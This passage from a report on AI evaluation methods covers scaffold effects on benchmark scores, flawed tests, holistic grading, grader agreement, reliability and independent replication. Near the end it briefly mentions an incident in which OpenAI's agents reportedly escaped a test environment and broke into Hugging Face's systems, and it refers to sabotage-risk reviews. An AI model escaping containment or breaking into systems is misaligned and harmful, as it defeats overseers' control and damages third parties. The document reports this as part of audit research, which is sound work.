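The pattern did not hold on GAIA, where the generalist scaffold beat Open Deep Research, a research scaffold from Hugging Face, with six of the nine model configurations that ran in both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning scored 64.2% in the generalist scaffold and 35.8% in Open Deep Research, while Claude Opus 4 without high reasoning scored 30.3% in the generalist scaffold and 57.6% in Open Deep Research. Switching scaffolds changed the two models' scores by more than 27 points in opposite directions. HAL's leaderboard lists the best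 run for each combination of model and scaffold, which favours combinations that were run more than once.

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the agents' logs and found that scaffolds can also leak answers. One scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer service test, included real test items among the worked examples in its prompt. The researchers noticed this only after paying for the runs, and excluded the results. On three other benchmarks, agents hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. Some of those failures may be due more to faulty software than to a weak model.

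### One shared scaffold or the best for each model

The dispute over which scaffold to use is now clearest in ARC-AGI-3. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives results for the model in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve private reasoning and compact long histories.

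| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for about $26,000 | 98.6% for about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for about $41,000 | 99.9% for about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for about $38,000 | 98.0% for about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for about $50,000 | 96.7% for about $23,000 |

The scaffold affects both the headline score and how much reasoning effort appears to matter. Effort appears to make a large difference in the standard scaffold but hardly any with the adapter, partly because every score with the adapter is already close to 100%.

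ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold because every model gets the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve each game. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. OpenAI argues that the scaffold removes memory its models normally have, both in training and in its products, so the scores are a poor guide to real use. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, since it recommends tests that use its own service. But the gain from memory is too large to dismiss, and the same scaffold can suit some models much better than others.

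Giving each model its best scaffold creates a different problem, because scores then depend partly on how much work went into tuning each scaffold. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time horizon study and less on the rest.

Comparing a score from one approach with a score from the other is worse than using either approach for both models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard scaffold, where Astra had scored 62.7%. On the standard scaffold, Astra's lead was still large, but it was 55 points instead of 92. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels.

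The right scaffold depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models, evaluators should run them all in the same scaffold, and preferably in a second one to see whether the ranking holds. To find the most a model can do, they should look for its best scaffold and record how much effort the search took. To predict performance in ordinary use, they should test the product people will have and repeat the test when it changes.

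### Tuning without spoiling the test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the items used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It proposes using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. This split prevents the mistake only if the sets do not overlap and evaluators do not look at the final set until they have finished tuning. Evaluators should also record how they allocated the items, every setting they tried and why they chose the final settings. The AI Security Institute adds that researchers should begin with a baseline and a pilot study, and report techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

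The suggested shares are hard to apply to small benchmarks. GAIA's 86 Level 2 questions might divide into 4 for exploration, 61 for tuning and 21 for evaluation. At 80% accuracy, a score on 21 questions has a margin of error of about 17 points, which is too wide to detect most of the scaffold effects that Starace measured. The Network's guidance is mainly for tests without agents, although the Network considers many of the practices suitable for agents too.

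Evaluators with few tasks could tune on a different benchmark and keep all of the original for the final score, though the tuning may transfer poorly. They also need to keep closely related tasks in the same set, since two repairs to the same program may share a solution. If they change the scaffold after seeing the final score, the evaluation set has become part of the tuning set, and they need new tasks.

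### What to disclose

A reader needs the following details to judge how far the scaffold contributed to a score:

- The exact model version, the company that served it, the reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on.
- The scaffold's name and version, preferably with its code and full instructions.
- The tools available, including any internet access and blocked sites.
- The treatment of memory: whether private reasoning stays in the history, and what the scaffold deletes or summarises.
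- The limits on turns, tokens, time and money, and the stopping rule.
- The retry rule, and how crashes and refusals count towards the score.
- The tuning effort for each model, and the items used for it.
- For a comparison, whether every model had the same scaffold, and any results from a second one.

Two recent system cards illustrate parts of this list. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected that level from "max effort" to "high effort" and recorded the change in the card. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra also has a dated change log, and one entry clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, which helps readers judge whether those tests could have influenced the training. Neither this entry nor Anthropic's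 correction identifies a scaffold, so an outsider would need much more information to rebuild the tests.

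## Does a passed test mean the work was done well?

An agent's score depends on its scaffold, which affects the work it hands in, and on how evaluators judge that work. Most evaluators use an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests. A program can pass every test and still be unusable because it breaks another feature or because nobody else could maintain it. A good program can also fail because the tests check for something that wasn't in the task instructions. Holistic scoring, which grades the whole piece of work, is meant to avoid both errors.

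### Holistic scoring and multi-measure reporting

In AI evaluation, "holistic" can also mean reporting several measures side by side. The best-known example is HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced it with 16 core scenarios, each combining a task, a subject area and a language. The seven measures were accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The researchers measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and measure. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) explains that taking every measure in the same scenarios makes trade-offs visible. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

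Reporting several measures does not correct a faulty one. If the unit tests miss a bug, also reporting the program's cost and speed will not reveal it. A holistic grade might reveal it, but readers cannot tell from a single grade what the work cost or whether the system would succeed again.

### Correct work that fails the tests

Besides contamination, faulty tests led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

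| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the description does not give | 35.5% | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution without a function of that name fails |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three faults and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one |
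| Other | 5.1% | |

This share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 struggled with, and a model can struggle because a test rejects correct solutions. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, but it did not cover 362 of the 500. Since o3 apparently passed the tests for those 362 consistently, they are less likely to reject correct work, though some may be too lenient. If no model could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

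The later audit of SWE-bench Pro found that tests could wrongly fail a solution as well as wrongly pass one. OpenAI reports that engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault they named most often was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass.

### Poor work that passes the tests

Even thorough tests of a program's behaviour do not cover its documentation or the readability of its code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic and holistic grading on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 attempts, each at a different task. None could be merged into its project without substantial extra work.

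| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that the four attempts that passed needed another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the original tasks took. But the sample is small, and even if half of all passing attempts were ready to merge, all four would fall short about 6% of the time. METR's researchers also did the grading themselves and knew that an AI had written the code. Both projects have stricter standards than most software projects.

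A larger study by METR (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project adopts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 tasks, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 of the original human solutions and did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, which the projects had already adopted.

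METR divided every acceptance rate by the 68% baseline to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. Its figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that maintainers would have accepted their work on about 23%. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives about 34%, which is 24 points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

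The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points. A true baseline of 55% would reduce the gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would raise it to about 30, so the gap is substantial either way. The evidence that the gap is growing over time is much weaker, because that result disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available when released.

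METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models, but the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human contributors usually do. METR therefore does not present the gap as a fundamental limit on what models can do. It also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, but it had not chosen those tasks at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that such cases may be more common. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

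A maintainer's decision isn't a perfect standard either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that projects had adopted. Eighteen met the study's standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Rejections can be just as hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected changes by agents and found a visible technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had problems such as duplication or inactivity, and the reason for the rest was unclear.

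### Shadow evaluations of AI research

Some work has no automatic test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues introduced shadow evaluations for such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). An agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

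The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about language model personas, and the other was about a way to detect when the data in a table differ from what a model expects. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for inference and additional computing time for experiments. It worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The authors graded its papers as they would conference submissions, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

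The agents did all the engineering, and the graders found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. They also left more than half of their inference budget unused. An automatic check of whether the experiments ran would have missed all of these weaknesses.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. If agents could produce acceptable work on 30% of such questions, which was the median forecast of twelve of the study's coauthors before it began, two attempts would both fail about half the time. The two rejections are therefore only weak evidence against that forecast. The detailed reviews are more informative than the count, because both papers were well below the standard and for similar reasons. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6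 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, showed most of the same weaknesses.

The graders, who were also coauthors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, reports plans for a larger sample and an interest in adding "adversarial collaborators" to the core team. It would also help to have other researchers spend six days on the same questions, as a human baseline like the one in METR's study, and then have the graders score all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

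### Making human judgement dependable

Reviewers can be inconsistent even when they do not know the author, so blinding alone is not enough. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

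A rubric gives every grader the same criteria. In its 2025 study, METR marked each attempt 0 or 1 on the five problems in its table and counted an attempt as complete only if it had none of them. A rubric also shows why the work failed, though it can miss faults that its writers did not anticipate.

Using several graders reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each grader is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority vote of five about 94%. The benefit is smaller when graders share a misunderstanding or influence one another. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before they saw the AI system's analysis. They sent disagreements for further review.

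Evaluators should also report how often the graders agree, but a simple percentage can be misleading. Suppose two graders each accept 90 of 100 pieces of work. They both accept 82, both reject 2 and disagree on 16, so they agree 84% of the time. Two graders who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A statistic called kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

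Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here, observed agreement is 0.84 and chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. The Brennan–Prediger version instead calculates chance agreement as if graders picked every option equally often. With two options, chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa rises to 0.68. Evaluators therefore need to name the version they use, and preferably publish the counts. Even a high kappa shows only that the graders agree, since they may all be wrong in the same way.

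### Checking a model grader against people

Evaluators often use a language model to grade answers because human grading is slow and expensive. To check the model's grades, they can have people grade a random sample of the answers without seeing those grades, then compare the two sets. They should calculate separate error rates for good and bad work, because overall agreement can be high even when the model is too lenient.

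Suppose a model grader accepts 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A system with a true accuracy of 50% would score 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 57.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 87.5%. The grader shrinks a 40-point difference to 30. If r is the reported score, s the share of good answers accepted and f the share of bad answers accepted, evaluators can correct the score with

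true accuracy = (r − f)/(s − f)

For the first system, this gives (0.575 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 50%. The correction assumes the grader makes the same kinds of mistake with every system, so the human check should include answers from each system.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is a partial example of such a check. The categories of fault its AI investigators flagged overlapped with the engineers' judgements in 74% of cases. The investigators were worse at noticing lenient tests, which they named as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while the engineers did so in 9.4%.

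The sample also has to contain both good and bad work. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders. But both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. An outside reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the ranking of agents can depend on the judge, which is a reason to repeat close comparisons with a second judge.

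### A review of 445 benchmarks

A test can measure the wrong ability even when the grader marks every answer correctly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
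|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the test is a valid measure | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a set answer | 81.3% |
| Scores at least partly with a language model | 17.1% |
| Scores at least partly with human ratings | 13.0% |

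Bean and colleagues give the school mathematics test GSM8K as one example. Its problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer does not show which of these failed. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but less clearly a valid test of logical reasoning. Similarly, exams designed for students without calculators use convenient numbers, so a high score may not predict how well a model handles larger ones.

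The percentages are approximate because a single expert judged most of the benchmarks. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 46, with an average Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524. For a question with two options, that means they agreed on about 76% of the papers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published outside these conferences.

### Measuring reliability

One good piece of work does not show that a system will produce another. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups:

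| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when instructions are worded differently, tools fail or data formats change |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences are |

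They measure consistency of results by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaging over all tasks. Suppose two agents both score 60%. One always solves the same six tasks out of ten, so p is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task, so its consistency is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second could fail on any task.

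An erratic agent looks more consistent than it is when it is run only a few times. With five runs per task, as in this study, the second agent's measured consistency would average about 0.23, because its observed share of successes would often differ from 60% by chance.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on GAIA and on the customer service test TAU-bench. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, and less than accuracy did. Recent models had better-calibrated confidence and broke fewer rules. But their results still varied between runs, and many models remained sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions. The researchers left safety out of the overall average so that averaging would not hide rare but catastrophic failures.

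Faulty answer keys also distort these measures. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of TAU-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the main analysis used only the other 26. On the full set, most agents looked less predictable, partly because an agent that was confident and right could be scored as wrong. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and used a language model to judge safety.

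How much reliability a system needs depends on how people use it. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers argue that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but not for an agent that acts alone.

### The cost of holistic scoring, and how common it is

Automatic tests are easy to repeat and apply the same rule to every system. Holistic grading relies on experts, who are scarce and whose standards can differ or change over time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review needed specialists and took days, and they spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. OpenAI describes the holistic grading of GDPval, its collection of tasks written by professionals, as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

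Evaluators can save reviewers' time by running automated tests on every task and having people grade a random sample. Suppose a model passes the tests on 400 of 500 tasks, and reviewers accept 30 of 50 randomly chosen passes. The estimated share of tasks with usable work is 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. At half an hour per review, grading the sample takes 25 hours, compared with 200 hours for all 400 passes. Reviewers should also grade some of the failures, since some good work may have failed the tests.

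Another approach is to turn expert judgement into reusable criteria. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark of the same name from the company Cognition, which uses criteria from more than 20 open-source maintainers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest part, the best result at the time. Those tasks were selected for difficulty, so the score doesn't show how often maintainers would reject the model's everyday work.

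Holistic scoring still appears uncommon, although nobody has counted it directly. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 1.8% of benchmarks relied entirely on human ratings, and some of those ratings may concern short answers rather than whole pieces of work. The review stops at 2024, and interest has grown since. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* surveys ten prominent tests, all from a single year, that use long, realistic tasks and detailed human assessment.

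## Do independent evaluators get the same results?

Outsiders often find leaks, lucky runs and faulty graders by repeating an evaluation. They can do this in four ways, and agreement shows something different in each. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 80% of a 500-item benchmark, and outsiders find nothing to contradict it:

| What the outsiders do | What agreement shows | What it leaves open |
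|---|---|---|
| Rerun the developer's code on the same items | The score was not a slip or an unusually lucky run | Any fault in the code, grader or items, because the rerun has it too |
| Rebuild the test from its published description | The score does not depend on a detail the developer left out | Whether the items leaked or have wrong answers |
| Test the same claim on new items | The ability extends beyond the original items | Whether the claim holds for other kinds of task |
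| Check the developer's records | The published claim follows from the developer's own data | Whether those data are right |

Rerunning the code can reproduce a misleading score. Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell by 14 points after Cursor blocked access to the stored solutions, but anyone who ran the model in the benchmark's original containers could have matched the inflated score.

Disagreement is harder to interpret. The more the outsiders change, the more explanations there are besides an error by the developer.

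### Why honest repeats differ

A model's choice of tokens is partly random, so two runs can diverge after a few words. Researchers start the random choices from a number called a seed, and a new seed gives a new run.

Results can also differ when a model runs on a company's servers, because the company can update the model, its safeguards or its default settings without changing the name. An intermediary can also fail to pass on a setting, as Epoch AI found with reasoning effort. Hardware can affect results too, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. The tiny discrepancies this causes can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and therefore everything it writes afterwards.

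Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured several of these effects on small open models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). Their main test was AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to a model's score.

| What changed | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Seed | Standard deviation of about 3 to 8 points between runs on AIME 2024, for models with 1.5 billion parameters |
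| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Cut-off that excludes the least probable tokens | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | None for one model and 4.5 points for another on AIME 2024 |

Some of these differences are partly due to chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared five clusters, normally averaging ten runs on each. Runs vary so much that five such averages would typically spread over 4 or 5 points even on identical machines, so hardware may explain only part of the 8-point difference. The 4.5-point gap between software packages is four answers out of 90.

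The developers of these models had used very different settings for their own AIME scores. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some published scores came from one run and others were the average of 64. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

### Reported gains that did not reappear

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on the same software and hardware, with ten runs on each small test and the best settings they could find for each model. Several of the models were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B that their developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

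| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests. In the retest, none of the three models was significantly better than the starting model. Differences in settings, or in how the developers measured the starting model, seem the most likely explanation for the original figures. Lucky sampling is unlikely because the developers averaged 32 runs, which would reduce the noise to about one point.

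Other gains held up. DeepScaleR improved on every test, and models trained on worked solutions from stronger models did much better than the models they were built on. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, up from 12.3% before that training.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also suspect that some models were overfitted to the older test, AIME 2024. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on that test but only 4.7 on AIME 2025. This is weak evidence, because the difference between the two gains is about as large as its standard error.

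The study covers small open-weight models from early 2025, so its results do not show how often a retest would reproduce a large developer's scores.

### The same questions or similar ones

How closely a repeated evaluation should match the original depends on whether it uses the same questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) that benchmark accuracy, which covers a fixed set of questions, needs a different margin of error from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions.

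For example, DeepSeek's starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The usual formula for 30 items gives a larger standard error for a single run, 8.3 points, because it also includes the variation from which problems were on the test. Variances add, so the choice of problems accounts for 8.3² − 4.8², or about 45, of a total variance of about 68. Averaging over more runs reduces only the remaining 23.

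| 95% margin of error for | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 30 problems | 9.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Accuracy on similar problems | 16.2 points | 13.5 points |

Even with unlimited runs, the margin of error for similar problems would stay at about 13 points. Independent evaluators who rerun the same items should therefore get results closer to the developer's than the usual formula suggests. If they write new items, their results should differ more than the developer's repeated runs suggest.

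STILL-3's 6-point lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 is larger than chance would usually produce between two ten-run averages on the same 30 problems. But it led by only 1.7 points on AIME 2025 and 1 point on another competition, AMC 2023. Its advantage may be real on the AIME 2024 problems and still be weak evidence of greater ability in competition mathematics generally.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. They recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form,

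log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The method often gives narrower margins for generalized accuracy, at the price of more assumptions about the questions.

It also separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. NIST compares two tasks, one about simple tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each penguin question more consistently, but their success varied more from one penguin question to the next. With an equal number of questions in each task, the penguin score should therefore change less than the fallacy score when the same questions are rerun, but it could change more when new questions are used.

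### The Virology Capabilities Test

Two evaluators can also get different scores because they gave different tests under the same name. In the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. For its April 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model chooses a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on that version.

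SecureBio later published its recommended method, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested the same two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a clear improvement. OpenAI's version had suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use the case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to show how a change of format can alter the conclusion.

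OpenAI's 59% came from the single-answer version of the test, which SecureBio did not run, so this was not a failed replication. OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions.

Requiring a model to select every correct answer can magnify a small difference in knowledge. If each question had five statements to judge, and a model's judgements were independent, a model that judged 81% of statements correctly would get 35% of questions fully right (0.81⁵), and one that judged 85% correctly would get 44%. Reed and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that scores on the easier version had reached their ceiling. OpenAI's report gave no confidence intervals for the test, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the tie might hide.

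Comparisons with people can have the same flaw. Reed and colleagues add human scores to a chart of results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their caption notes that the virology experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. The chart therefore makes Gemini look better against the experts than it should.

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra also differ because of the method, specifically the scaffold. Independent evaluators can avoid confusion by first repeating the developer's evaluation and then changing one thing at a time.

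### Cost, access and contract terms

Repeating an agent evaluation can be expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's study eight times would cost about $320,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for the original study. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent for one run, or $76,000 for eight. TAU-bench's airline tasks are far cheaper, with one run costing between $0.31 and $180, depending on the model and scaffold.

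According to Hugging Face, universities, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach the limits of their technical ability. Even if they could afford eight runs of an evaluation, which would cut the error from variation between runs by nearly two thirds, the error from the choice of tasks would remain.

Researchers have found ways to rank models on ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks with 100 to 200 times less computation, but for agents the best reductions are only 2 to 3.5 times. Evaluators can also spot-check a reported score. If a developer reports 80% on 500 tasks, rerunning a random 100 of them costs about a fifth as much and has a margin of error of no more than about 8 points. That is enough to detect a 14-point drop, as on SWE-bench Pro, but not a 3-point drop.

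Hugging Face also argues that evaluators waste money by repeating one another's runs, because most publish only a total score. It proposes that they share their complete results in a common format called Every Eval Ever, a project it is promoting. Outsiders could then regrade answers without paying to generate new ones, although any fault in the original run would also affect their results.

Even with enough money, independent evaluators can't reproduce a result if the model or the test is unavailable. Outsiders can't rerun a hosted model after its developer withdraws it, and they can't run models that companies use only internally. Tests can also be private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, none of which were public.

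Contract terms can limit even the investigators a company invites. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

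### METR's check of Anthropic's records

METR had much more access at Anthropic, where its staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

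According to METR's summary, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR training metrics, compute figures, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It therefore checked what followed from Anthropic's records but did not rerun the tests behind them. If contamination had inflated a benchmark score, the error could have carried over into METR's calculation.

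METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Several analyses of that index gave different answers:

| Analysis of the index | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
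|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR says the lower figure may mean that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which an outsider with only the public report could not have done. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review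 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its earlier *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave compute and training details as examples of what Anthropic could not publish, and presented deep access for outside evaluators as the alternative.

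The explanation is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, as METR acknowledges. From the published analyses of the index alone, a reader could conclude that progress had barely accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR settled on a figure near two partly because of the redacted evidence.

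METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, which gives some reason to trust that judgement. METR (2026) did not think the February risk report adequately supported its conclusion. One objection was that a survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample and too coarse questions to reveal much about overall risk. For an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the report both with and without redactions, which allows a reviewer to judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind.

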